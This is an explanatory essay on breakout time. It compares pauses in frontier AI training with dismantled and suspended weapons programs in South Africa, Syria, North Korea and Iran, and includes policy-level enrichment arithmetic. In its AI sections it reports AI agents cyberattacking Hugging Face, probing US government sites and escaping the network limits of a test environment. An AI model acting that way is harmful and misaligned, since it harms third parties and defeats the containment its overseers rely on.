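# Breakout time and reversibility: pausing frontier AI compared with dismantling weapons programs

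## What breakout time is and why it bears on restraint

Breakout time is how long a state or company needs, after deciding to abandon a restraint, to reach the capability that the restraint ruled out. A restraint is a decision not to pursue a capability that is within reach. For example, a country with the engineers and uranium for a bomb may choose not to build one, and an AI developer with the chips for a more powerful model may choose not to train it. Arms controllers have worried about breakout since at least the 1970s, when they asked how much warning they would get if a treaty partner changed course. The same question now applies to AI because developers have begun to pause. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted training of its newest models twice between July and September 2026.

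South Africa destroyed its nuclear bombs in the early 1990s. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, calls it the only country to have produced nuclear weapons and then given them up voluntarily. By 1994, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), it had also dismantled the infrastructure that produced them and placed its enriched uranium under international inspection. OpenAI announced its first halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security, but it gave up no chips, data, staff or models. To get the bomb back, South Africa would have had to rebuild its weapons and the workshops that made them, while OpenAI only had to restart its software.

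South Africa dismantled its program, destroying or converting the weapons, plants or materials. OpenAI suspended its program but kept the means to resume. Nuclear restraint can take either form. The United States and Russia agreed in 2002 to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, but, as Bukharin points out in *A Breakdown of Breakout*, the treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads or missiles it took out of service. Either could return them to service. Many programs are partly dismantled and partly suspended, so it helps to classify each part separately. South Africa's uranium still existed after its bombs were gone, and an AI developer could delete a model but keep the chips that trained it.

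### Where the term comes from

In arms control, "breakout" first referred to an event. In the 1970s, American analysts feared that the Soviet Union might prepare forbidden weapons in secret and then reveal or use them all at once. *Breakout Warning* (Perry, 1977), a study for the US arms control agency, defined breakout as "a process of weapons deployment designed to alter significantly the strategic balance". Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, written during Ronald Reagan's presidency, said military planners used the term to mean that one side declares itself free of a treaty and suddenly fields large numbers of banned weapons.

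Perry estimated that developing and deploying a new intercontinental missile would take four to eight years, long enough for the other side to notice test flights and construction. Cruise missiles and mobile launchers seemed quicker to deploy and easier to hide, and Perry doubted that satellites would give enough warning of them.

Later analysts of Iran's nuclear program used "breakout" to describe a length of time rather than an event. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that breakout time is how long a country would take to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, usually 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Breakout time became the common yardstick for the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The Obama White House said in *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* that the deal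 lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to twelve or more.

A country with enough uranium for a bomb still has to build the weapon. The Arms Control Association cites a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 that Iran would need six months to make the material and about two years to build the weapon. An estimate can therefore change fourfold depending on the endpoint, and people who quote the shorter figure as the time to a weapon make the danger look closer than it is. The definition at the start of this section uses the later endpoint, the capability itself.

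In *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, Henderson (2021) describes breakout in the technical sense as reaching a weapons capability before diplomatic pressure or military action can prevent it. On this view, a breakout time is long or short only relative to the response window, the time others have to detect and answer a secret advance before it becomes decisive. Breakout time also measures capacity, not intent. Iran's breakout time fell during 2019 and 2020, while American intelligence saw no decision to build a bomb. Analysts use the term "latency" for this standing ability to build a weapon that one does not have.

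### What an AI developer keeps when it stops

A trained AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. A developer produces the weights in a training run, in which thousands of chips process data for weeks or months and adjust the numbers a little at each step. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the software gives the model tasks, scores its attempts and shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. (OpenAI stopped this stage for two weeks.) The chips, data centers and electricity used for this work are usually called compute. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

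Hardware on this scale fails often. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modeling the performance of large training runs, cites 419 unexpected failures in the 54 days Meta spent training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Developers therefore save their progress regularly. A saved copy, or checkpoint, contains the weights and whatever else the software needs to continue as if it had not stopped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the optimizer's internal values (which shape the next adjustment), the state of the random number generators and the step count, and suggests saving every five to ten minutes on a cluster of 512 chips. After a crash, the system loads the latest checkpoint and continues. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) estimates a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips. Recovery at that scale takes up to ten minutes by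 the ordinary method, and the paper's own method cuts the stall to three.

A deliberate halt also relies on checkpoints, so it loses at most the work done since the last one. The chips go idle or move to other jobs, and the data, code and weights stay where they were. To lose the run, someone would have to delete the files separately.

Ten minutes, however, is the minimum for a developer that wants to continue exactly as before, and a developer that paused for a reason usually wants to change something first. OpenAI's pause followed a cyberattack by its AI agents on the startup Hugging Face. The company then examined its jobs one by one, and in mid-August many were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run also remained on hold. In September an agent got past the network limits of its test environment, and OpenAI paused again. The Chinese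 newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the company said it would abandon the affected run and begin a new one with stronger alignment measures, meaning training intended to keep the model to its assigned purpose. Days or weeks seem a better estimate than minutes, and they cover only the time needed to resume work.

### Restart, breakout and catch-up

Restart time, breakout time and catch-up time are easy to confuse. Restart time is how long a developer takes to get halted work going again after deciding to resume. Breakout time starts at the same decision but ends later, when the developer reaches the capability that the pause ruled out. Catch-up time is how long a competitor that keeps working needs to draw level with a developer that has halted.

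Suppose a developer stops when it is six months of work short of a forbidden capability, with a rival six months behind it.

| Month | Event | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer halts | Catch-up time starts |
| 9 | The developer decides to resume | Restart time and breakout time start |
| 9.5 | The halted run is going again | Restart time: half a month |
| 12 | The rival reaches the level at which the developer stopped | Catch-up time: 12 months |
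| 15.5 | The developer reaches the forbidden capability | Breakout time: 6.5 months |

Most of these figures are invented, but the twelve months come from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a leading and a following AI power. One might expect a rival six months behind to need six months. It needs longer in Gan's model because much of its progress comes from the leader, through ideas and methods that spread, and this source dries up as the gap closes. If the follower's own research advances at speed *a*, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month, then after the leader halts the gap shrinks at the rate *a* + *δG*. It reaches zero after

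*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*)

months, where *G*₀ is the gap at the halt. When diffusion initially contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, catch-up takes twice as long as the original lead.

The twelve months are an assumption, though. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the follower's research speed and the rate of diffusion to them. The result also depends on the rival. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

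These durations also shorten during a pause, because developers keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. If both sides stop and the follower later breaks the agreement in secret, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it starts at the outset, 8.6 months if it starts after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years. Similarly, the six months of work remaining for the developer in the table would take less time by month 9. Gan calculates the response window by subtracting the time the leader needs to restart from the follower's catch-up time. With a restart time of two weeks and a catch-up time of twelve months, the leader has eleven and a half months to notice the violation.

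### Two opposing inferences

A short restart time supports two conclusions that pull in opposite directions.

A developer gives up little by trying a pause that is easy to undo. This is an argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A developer unsure whether its next model will be safe can stop, investigate, and carry on if the findings are reassuring. If it had sold its chips and erased its weights, it could make little use of the same findings. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a developer can also make up part of the lost time after a pause, because it resumes with more chips than it had when it stopped.

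Even a short pause has some drawbacks. In the same paper's model, a three-month pause delays the next milestone by the full three months, and a competitor can use that time. The AI system the developer already has still exists, with whatever danger it carries. Without growth in compute, a pause that teaches the developer nothing only prolongs exposure to that danger. So even when the drawbacks are small, the case for a trial pause depends a good deal on what the developer expects to learn from it.

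The other conclusion is that rivals have little reason to trust a pause that is easy to undo. This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make its promise believable because it will later have both the ability and a reason to break it. In a numerical example from Gan's model, two countries each get a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other waits, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better still by cheating while the other pauses, and each knows this of the other. The values are illustrative, and the argument depends only on their order. A promise to pause does not change that order. Destroying the means to resume might, because a cheater would then need years to gain the advantage, whereas a country that had only suspended its program could gain it much sooner.

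In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir argues against pauses in general. Inspectors can visit a uranium enrichment plant, Amir writes, but data, algorithms, compute and talent are spread across the world economy, so a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating. Compute is easier to inspect than this suggests, because it sits in large buildings and draws a lot of power. The AI Futures Project's own plan for a pause, as Gan describes it, has inspectors counting chips and auditing data centers. Amir's argument is stronger for algorithms and talent, which inspectors can't count in that way.

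The two conclusions are consistent, because the party that pauses cares how little it gives up, while the party that watches cares whether the pause is credible. They conflict only when the pause needs the watching party's cooperation. OpenAI stopped in August to repair its own security, and it benefited from the repairs whether or not anyone else believed in the pause. A developer that stops in the hope that others will stop too gains much less if they continue.

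### Who restrains and who judges

Either a developer or a state may restrain itself, and either a rival firm or a rival state may judge that restraint. News reports often don't distinguish between firms and states. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that when OpenAI paused in August, its competitor Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. In September, OpenAI and the American government took different positions. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that, in the same week as OpenAI's pause, President Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes", citing the American lead over China.

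A company's executives can end a voluntary pause whenever they like. If a government ordered the halt, the company must wait for the government to lift the order, however quickly its engineers could reload a checkpoint. But one company's voluntary pause doesn't commit its government to anything, and other companies in the country may still be training. A rival laboratory deciding whether to match a pause by OpenAI would want to know when OpenAI's next model was likely to appear, while officials in Beijing would want to know whether any American developer was still at work.

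## How long a dismantled weapons program takes to rebuild

Breakout time for a dismantled program is the time it takes to rebuild, which depends more on what the state kept than on how much it destroyed. A weapons program needs material, such as enriched uranium, and plants to make it. It also needs designs, skilled people, and aircraft or missiles to deliver the weapons. To estimate the rebuild time, an analyst checks which of these the state destroyed, converted or kept, and works out how long each missing item would take to replace.

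The durations don't simply add up, because a state can design a weapon while it builds a plant. If *m* is the time to obtain the material, *d* the time to design and make the other parts, *v* the time to prepare a delivery system and *a* the time for final work that needs all of these, then the rebuild time is

*T* = max(*m*, *d*, *v*) + *a*

When a state rebuilds the components of a weapons program in parallel, the slowest job determines the total time. Suppose producing the material takes five years and making the parts takes one. If the state has shredded its drawings, making the parts takes three years, but the total is still five. If the state still has its material, shredding the drawings lengthens the rebuild from one year to three.

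Estimates of how long a weapon takes to build can be wrong about which steps can overlap. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, gives an example from *Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 study led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter. It considered countries that had reactors but no way to extract plutonium from the used fuel. Wohlstetter's team allowed four years for an extraction plant and one year for work on the weapon, and estimated a total of four years by assuming that both could happen at the same time. Sagan objects that nobody can make plutonium parts before the plant has produced plutonium, so the total should be between four and five years.

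Looking for the slowest step also works better than counting assets. Sagan criticizes an index by the political scientists Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, who scored countries on seven indicators, including electricity supply and car manufacturing. For 2001 the index rated Egypt, which had two research reactors, above South Africa, which had built six bombs and still held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

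### South Africa with and without its uranium

In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020), Kelley counts one demonstration device, five complete weapons and a seventh device that South Africa never finished. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, examined the program for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

President F. W. de Klerk took office in September 1989 and soon ordered an end to South Africa's nuclear weapons program. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the dismantling committee, gives these dates. The plant that enriched uranium for the bombs closed on 1 February 1990. Engineers began taking the devices apart in July 1990 and had largely finished by June 1991. On 10 July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.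 The last of the bomb uranium went back to the corporation during the night of 5 September, and the first IAEA team arrived in November.

South Africa still had weapon drawings and hardware after it dismantled its bombs. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, quotes the physicist David Albright's account that South Africa began destroying detailed drawings and major components only in 1992, and that some lesser parts survived into 1994. Kelley writes that South Africa kept the devices intact, without their uranium, until 1993 as a hedge, but Stumpf's account contradicts this. If Kelley is right, then for more than a year after it joined the treaty, South Africa could perhaps have rearmed within months.

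By the mid-1990s South Africa had lost most of its ability to make new bomb material. Workers were dismantling the bomb program's enrichment plant under IAEA supervision. A second, much larger plant kept making fuel for a nuclear power station until March 1995, when it closed because, according to Stumpf, its costs were too high.

South Africa was less consistent in destroying its records. South African History Online reports that about 12,000 documents were destroyed, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive argues that a later government would have to repeat much of the research. Kelley found the destruction less thorough. The engineers in charge paid little attention to computer programs or to files at the Atomic Energy Corporation. They also kept a full set of manufacturing papers for each device as evidence for inspectors. They cut up the steel parts but stored the pieces, which could have served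 as models.

According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the program employed 300 people when it ended, about half of them directly on weapons. Half the workforce at the program's newest site lost their jobs in 1991. Some key staff and much of the equipment moved to a neighboring metalworks. The skills were scattered, but in the 1990s most of the people who had them were still alive and many still worked in industry.

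South Africa also kept the uranium. The Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives* put the remaining stock in 2015 at about 220 kilograms, enough for half a dozen bombs. The old South African design used an estimated 55 kilograms per bomb, so the stock would make only about four of those. President Obama asked South Africa in 2011 to convert the stock into reactor fuel, and President Jacob Zuma refused. Officials said the uranium had commercial value, mainly for making medical isotopes. Others in the country said keeping it gave South Africa the standing of a state like Japan, which could build a bomb but has not.

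With this stock of bomb material, the most relevant estimate of the time to a first bomb is one year. Wohlstetter's team applied its estimate in 1977 to nine countries, including South Africa, that they believed had full access to bomb material. Without the stock, the estimate is about five years. Sagan takes this figure from Robert Harney and colleagues (2006), who divided a first uranium bomb project into 196 tasks. They found that a state starting with processed uranium ore would need 260 weeks to produce six weapons in a crash program, or 338 weeks at a normal pace. If it already had a prototype enrichment plant, its first weapon would still take 216 weeks.

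South Africa's original program is a useful check on both estimates, since neither team was writing about South Africa after dismantlement. South Africa began building its enrichment plant in 1971 and did not have enough uranium for a device until the second half of 1979, more than eight years later. The rest of a device was ready by then, and final assembly took only months, with the uranium loaded that November. This timeline supports the one-year figure and makes the five-year figure look fast, although a second attempt would benefit from experience. Sagan notes that both estimates draw on American experience and assume a competent organization. Harney's team also assumed much careful testing that a state in a hurry might skip.

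One year would be enough to build only a crude device. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that South Africa's state arms company rejected the 1979 device as unsafe and undeliverable, and did not complete a weapon that met its own standards until August 1987. By that measure, South Africa needed almost eight more years after it had the uranium. A government that wanted only to demonstrate a bomb could skip most of that work.

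South Africa would need years to rearm only if it could not use its own uranium. The main obstacle to using it is international inspection. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) describes a secured vault under round-the-clock IAEA surveillance. If the government took the uranium back, other countries would probably know at once and would have up to a year to respond. They would have several years if the uranium had been sent abroad.

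The IAEA's inspections in South Africa after 1991 put the most effort into accounting for uranium. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, estimates that investigating the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field, while the uranium accounts took hundreds. From 1993, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the agency also set up ways to detect a revived program early. It monitored machine tools and presses until 2004, by which time they had dispersed to other industries. It did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Libya, which gave up a much less advanced program in 2003, had to let the United States remove even a storage cylinder of uranium gas. Kelley attributes the difference to other governments trusting South Africa but not Libya.

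### Chemical weapons plants

Chemical weapons are harder to eliminate permanently, because the same industry that can make them also makes pesticides and medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore covers production plants as well as weapons. The original members had to close every plant within 90 days, start destroying it within a year and finish within ten years. A member with a compelling need could ask to convert a plant to peaceful use instead, but had to remove its specialized equipment. Members have declared 97 plants, destroyed about three-quarters of them and converted the rest.

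The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no minimum rebuild time, but it requires that a converted plant be no easier to turn back to weapons production than any other civilian plant that does not handle the most dangerous listed chemicals. Conversion can therefore remove a state's head start, but the state keeps whatever ability to make weapons its civilian chemical industry provides. For ten years after a conversion, inspectors may enter the plant at any time and see all of it. The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, then decides how much inspection should continue.

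Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and within weeks had wrecked the essential equipment at its declared plants. The last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. Yet investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW found that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on the town of Talmenes in April 2014, six months after Syria joined. They also held the government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

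Neither attack required Syria to rebuild its declared program. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, which the convention lets countries keep for peaceful purposes, and the air force still had its helicopters. The investigators concluded that the sarin had most likely been made from an ingredient in Syria's original stockpile. Syria had probably either hidden some of that ingredient or kept the means to make more by the same process. An analyst who relied on the declaration would have estimated how long it would take to rebuild plants that Syria did not need. The slowest-step method works only if the inventory is complete, and the OPCW repeatedly said that it could not regard Syria's as complete.

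### How skill decays when people leave

A state can also lose a capability without destroying anything, if the people who know how to do the work leave. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and pass on in person, because documents do not fully record it. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned that if weapons design stopped for long enough, nobody would be left to pass this skill on. Nuclear weapons would then be uninvented in the limited sense that a later government would have to reinvent them, with help from archived equations and drawings.

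In interviews, American weapons designers said that computer models were only approximate and that designers needed years of practice to judge when to trust them. The history of national programs also suggests that information alone is not enough to build a bomb quickly, since the Soviet Union and Britain both knew a great deal about the American design and still took longer than the United States. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, opened in 1943 and tested a bomb 27 months later. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from its spies but took four years from the start of its crash program in August 1945. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took almost six years from its decision in January 1947.

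The United States later lost a skill of this kind by accident. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads, which a plant in Tennessee stopped making around 1989. In 2000, the government planned to refurbish those warheads and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. The agency built a new facility and followed the old method, but the product didn't work properly. Los Alamos eventually found that the material had depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its role. Production resumed in about 2008, after the problem had caused a year's delay and added $69 million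 in costs.

The United States also struggled to resume making plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado had made over a thousand a year at its peak. Federal agents raided it in June 1989 over environmental crimes, production stopped later that year, and it never restarted. In 1996 the government gave the work to Los Alamos, which made its first pit of acceptable quality in 2003 and its first for the stockpile in 2007. It produced about 30 over the next few years before stopping again. Congress then asked for 80 a year by 2030, and in 2021 officials conceded that they would miss the date. Lost skill explains only part of these delays. Los Alamos also had to work in an aging building under much stricter safety rules, and the government felt little urgency because it had thousands of old pits in storage.

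There are good objections to the uninvention thesis. The Soviet and British delays may be weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because both countries first had to build reactors and produce plutonium. In South Africa, too, the device was ready before the uranium. People who rebuild a bomb also know that it can work, which the first builders did not, and they have far better computers and machine tools.

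The skill required also depends on the weapon. In the 1960s, Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three years, though they never built it. The Institute for Science and International Security says that only about 20 people built South Africa's simple devices in the early 1980s. Fogbank and the new pits had to match existing weapons closely because the United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, but a state that wanted one crude bomb could accept much lower standards.

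These objections weaken the thesis more for simple designs than for the production of material. South Africa's enrichment staff needed years of trial and error, and a team starting now would have to repeat some of it. Staff can also take their skills elsewhere. Kelley suspects that underemployed South African engineers may have helped the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology to Libya and Iran. Losing staff seems to add the most time when the slowest step depends on a difficult industrial process and the people who ran it have retired, and to add little when the material is already in storage.

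The table below applies the method to each case. The South African times are estimates, while the Syrian and American times are actual. The table leaves out states such as North Korea and Iran, which had suspended rather than dismantled the relevant parts of their programs.

| Case | What the state kept | Slowest step | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, using its uranium | Bomb uranium, some records, engineers in other industries | Making a new device | About 1 year for a crude device (Wohlstetter's team) |
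| South Africa, without its uranium | Some records, engineers in other industries | Building an enrichment plant and producing uranium | About 5 years in a crash program, 6.5 at a normal pace (Harney and colleagues) |
| Converted chemical plants | Buildings, ordinary equipment, chemists | Replacing specialized equipment | No general figure; the convention's standard is a comparable civilian plant |
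| Syria | Civilian chlorine, aircraft, probably undeclared sarin ingredients or the means to make them | None for chlorine; unknown for sarin | Chlorine attack 6 months after joining the convention |
| Fogbank | Incomplete records, almost no experienced staff | Relearning the production process | About 8 years from the decision to refurbish the warheads |
| Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats | Plutonium, old pits, designs, a working laboratory | Restoring production to the required standard | 7 years from the 1996 decision to an acceptable pit, 11 to one for the stockpile |

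## How quickly suspended weapons programs resumed

A paused AI developer still has the means to resume, so the years that South Africa might need to rearm are a poor guide to how a pause would end. A closer comparison is a state that stopped testing weapons or shut a plant but could start again when it chose. If keeping the means allows a fast restart, such programs should have resumed within days or months. Four cases support this, though reaching a new military capability usually took much longer than restarting.

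Outsiders often learn of a decision to resume only when the government announces it, and by then the preparations may be almost finished. A rival's warning time can therefore be much shorter than the restart time.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. No treaty required them to stop, and no inspectors verified that they had. All three kept their laboratories, designers, test ranges and weapons.

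On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet news agency announced that tests would resume. The first explosion followed on 1 September. The American government had learned of the announcement through intelligence, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and replied about two hours after the broadcast.

The Soviet Union gave two days' notice before resuming tests, but its restart took longer. Andrei Sakharov, one of its leading weapons physicists, recalled in his memoirs that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the scientists on 10 July that tests would resume in the autumn. The restart took about seven and a half weeks from that meeting, and the decision may have been made earlier. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) states that Soviet interest in a test ban had visibly faded by early spring.

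The Soviet government blamed its decision to resume testing on the crisis over Berlin, where East Germany had begun building the Wall on 13 August. American analysts gave more weight to technical needs. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) lists missile defenses, very powerful warheads and lighter warheads, and notes that these motives had grown with time. Weapons designers kept working during the moratorium, so they accumulated ideas that only a test could settle.

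President Kennedy ordered American tests to resume on 5 September, but left open until 9 September an offer to ban all tests that produced fallout. On 15 September, ten days after the order and two weeks after the first Soviet test, the United States exploded a small device underground in Nevada. By then the United States had announced ten Soviet tests, three of them in the megaton range. The White House complained that the Soviet Union had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation".

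The Soviet Union was better prepared to resume testing because it had chosen the date. American preparations had been tentative. The document list in the State Department's *August 1961* shows that the White House did not ask for a standby test plan until 8 August. Test staff had worked out in July and August how much cable they needed, but apparently were not told to buy it until September. The Americans also moved slowly because whichever country tested first would be blamed. American intelligence thought Soviet leaders had expected the United States to test first and take that blame.

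A small underground test was also the easiest kind to arrange. The United States did not test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. A rival caught unprepared may be able to respond within days but still need most of a year to match what the other side is doing.

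### Yongbyon, frozen and then disabled

North Korea has twice halted plutonium production at its Yongbyon nuclear site under agreements with other governments. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to shut its small working reactor and the reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, and to stop building two larger reactors. In return the United States promised fuel oil and help getting power reactors less suited to making bombs. North Korea kept the whole site, including about 8,000 used fuel rods, which stayed in sealed containers under IAEA monitoring.

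North Korea's freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused the country of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the following month the United States and its partners suspended oil shipments. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen reactor. It expelled the inspectors in late December and had the reactor running by late February 2003, about eleven weeks after the announcement. The United States did not attack, and six-country talks opened that August.

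North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. American officials believed the bomb's plutonium came from Yongbyon, according to PBS News Hour's *North Korea Starts Disabling Nuclear Reactor* (2007). The restart took eleven weeks, but the breakout took almost four years if the capability the freeze was meant to prevent is a tested bomb. Four years is an upper limit because North Korea may have had a working bomb before it tested one.

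The freeze still kept North Korea from making roughly eight bombs' worth of plutonium, since the small reactor could make enough for about one bomb a year (The Washington Times, 2007). North Korea had only suspended work on the unfinished reactors, but years of neglect had nearly the same effect as dismantling them. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos who visited the site several times, judged that they were probably beyond saving by 2007 (slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies).

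In 2007 negotiators tried to make a second halt slower to reverse. North Korea closed the reactor in July, and Hecker described the status of the fuel and plutonium plants at that stage as "readily reversible". The next step was "disablement", which the Arms Control Association's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress* describes as altering the plants so that North Korea would need extra time and effort to use them again.

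Disablement in North Korea began in November 2007. Workers at the fuel plant removed and stored three dissolver tanks, seven conversion furnaces and eight lathes, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Hecker on Disablement* (2008). One of the first jobs at the reprocessing plant was to cut the chains on the cranes that moved used fuel, as Arms Control Today's *Disablement Begins But Process Unclear* reported. In June 2008 North Korea also blew up the reactor's cooling tower.

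Much of the removed equipment stayed at the site. Hecker (2008), in *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)*, concluded that the leadership had kept a hedge in case the agreement failed. Kim (2008), in *N. Korea Could Restart Nuclear Reactor Operation*, reported Hecker's estimate that regaining the old production rate of about six kilograms of plutonium a year would take six to 18 months, depending on how far the disabling went. Fuel was probably a large part of the delay, because Hecker allowed up to a year in his slides for machining one reactor load of new rods.

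The disabling work stalled in August 2008 in a dispute over verification and North Korea's place on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. PBS (2008) reported that, according to South Korean officials, North Korea had finished eight of 11 main steps and received half the energy aid it was due. The work resumed that October, but the agreement collapsed in April 2009, after the United Nations Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. North Korea expelled the inspectors on 14 April and said on 25 April that it was reprocessing used fuel again.

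The reactor stayed shut for longer. On 2 April 2013, after a third nuclear test and new sanctions, North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor, and satellite images showed steam by the end of August. Those five months are slightly under Hecker's lowest estimate, but North Korea had been free to prepare for four years. The disablement steps had slowed plutonium production but not uranium enrichment, and in 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a new enrichment plant in a building at the disabled fuel plant.

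### The Iran deal and its one-year margin

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep enriching uranium but limited how fast it could produce enough for a bomb. American negotiators had instructions to raise Iran's breakout time to one year and hold it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Breakout time, as usually defined for Iran, covers only making the material for one bomb.

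Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. Breakout time depends on how much separative work remains and how fast the centrifuges can do it:

*T* = (*W*ₛ + *W*ₙ) / (*N* × *r*)

*W*ₛ is the work needed to enrich the existing stock to weapons grade, *W*ₙ is the work needed to make the rest of the bomb's material from natural uranium, *N* is the number of centrifuges, and *r* is the work each centrifuge does in a year.

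According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, the deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type and keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, estimated that each of these centrifuges produces 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At the lower figure, all 5,060 would produce about 3,800 SWU a year.

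The permitted stock would yield about six of the 25 kilograms needed for a bomb, and enriching it would take only about 280 SWU. The other 19 kilograms would have to come from natural uranium, at about 193 SWU per kilogram, or some 3,650 SWU. The total is about 3,930 SWU, a little over twelve months' work. At 1 SWU per machine it would take a little over nine months. (These figures assume waste containing 1 percent uranium-235 when the stock is enriched and 0.3 percent when natural uranium is.)

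Partly enriched uranium shortens the time so much because most of the enrichment work is done in the early stages. With about 1,230 kilograms of gas, four times the limit, Iran could make the whole 25 kilograms from its stockpile. That would take about 1,160 SWU, or under four months with the same centrifuges. Negotiators could therefore accept a larger stockpile in return for fewer centrifuges.

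Iran was allowed to keep about 14,000 surplus centrifuges as spares instead of destroying them, and critics objected that it could bring them back into use. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replies that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of machines would take a long time, and that the one-year breakout estimate relied partly on this delay. The one-year margin therefore depended on a small uranium stock, a slow enrichment plant and the spare machines being in storage, with inspectors monitoring all three.

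President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and brought back sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year. On 8 May 2019 it announced that it would let its stock grow, and it gave the remaining members 60 days to relieve the economic pressure before it went further. *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019), published by JINSA, an advocacy group that had opposed the deal, predicted that the larger stock would shorten breakout time steadily but not suddenly, and that higher enrichment would shorten it faster. Iran passed the 300-kilogram stock limit at the start of July and the 3.67 percent enrichment limit a week later.

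By late February 2020, Iran had about five times the permitted stock of enriched uranium. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard 2020) put the breakout time at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. Breakout time had fallen by two-thirds within eight months of Iran's first breach. Iran began enriching to 60 percent in 2021, and in February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could make one bomb's worth of material in about 12 days.

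To produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, Iran would need about 44 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent and fewer than 60 separative work units (SWU). On paper, the centrifuges that the 2015 nuclear deal allowed could do that in under a week, because about 99 percent of the enrichment work is already done by the time uranium reaches 60 percent.

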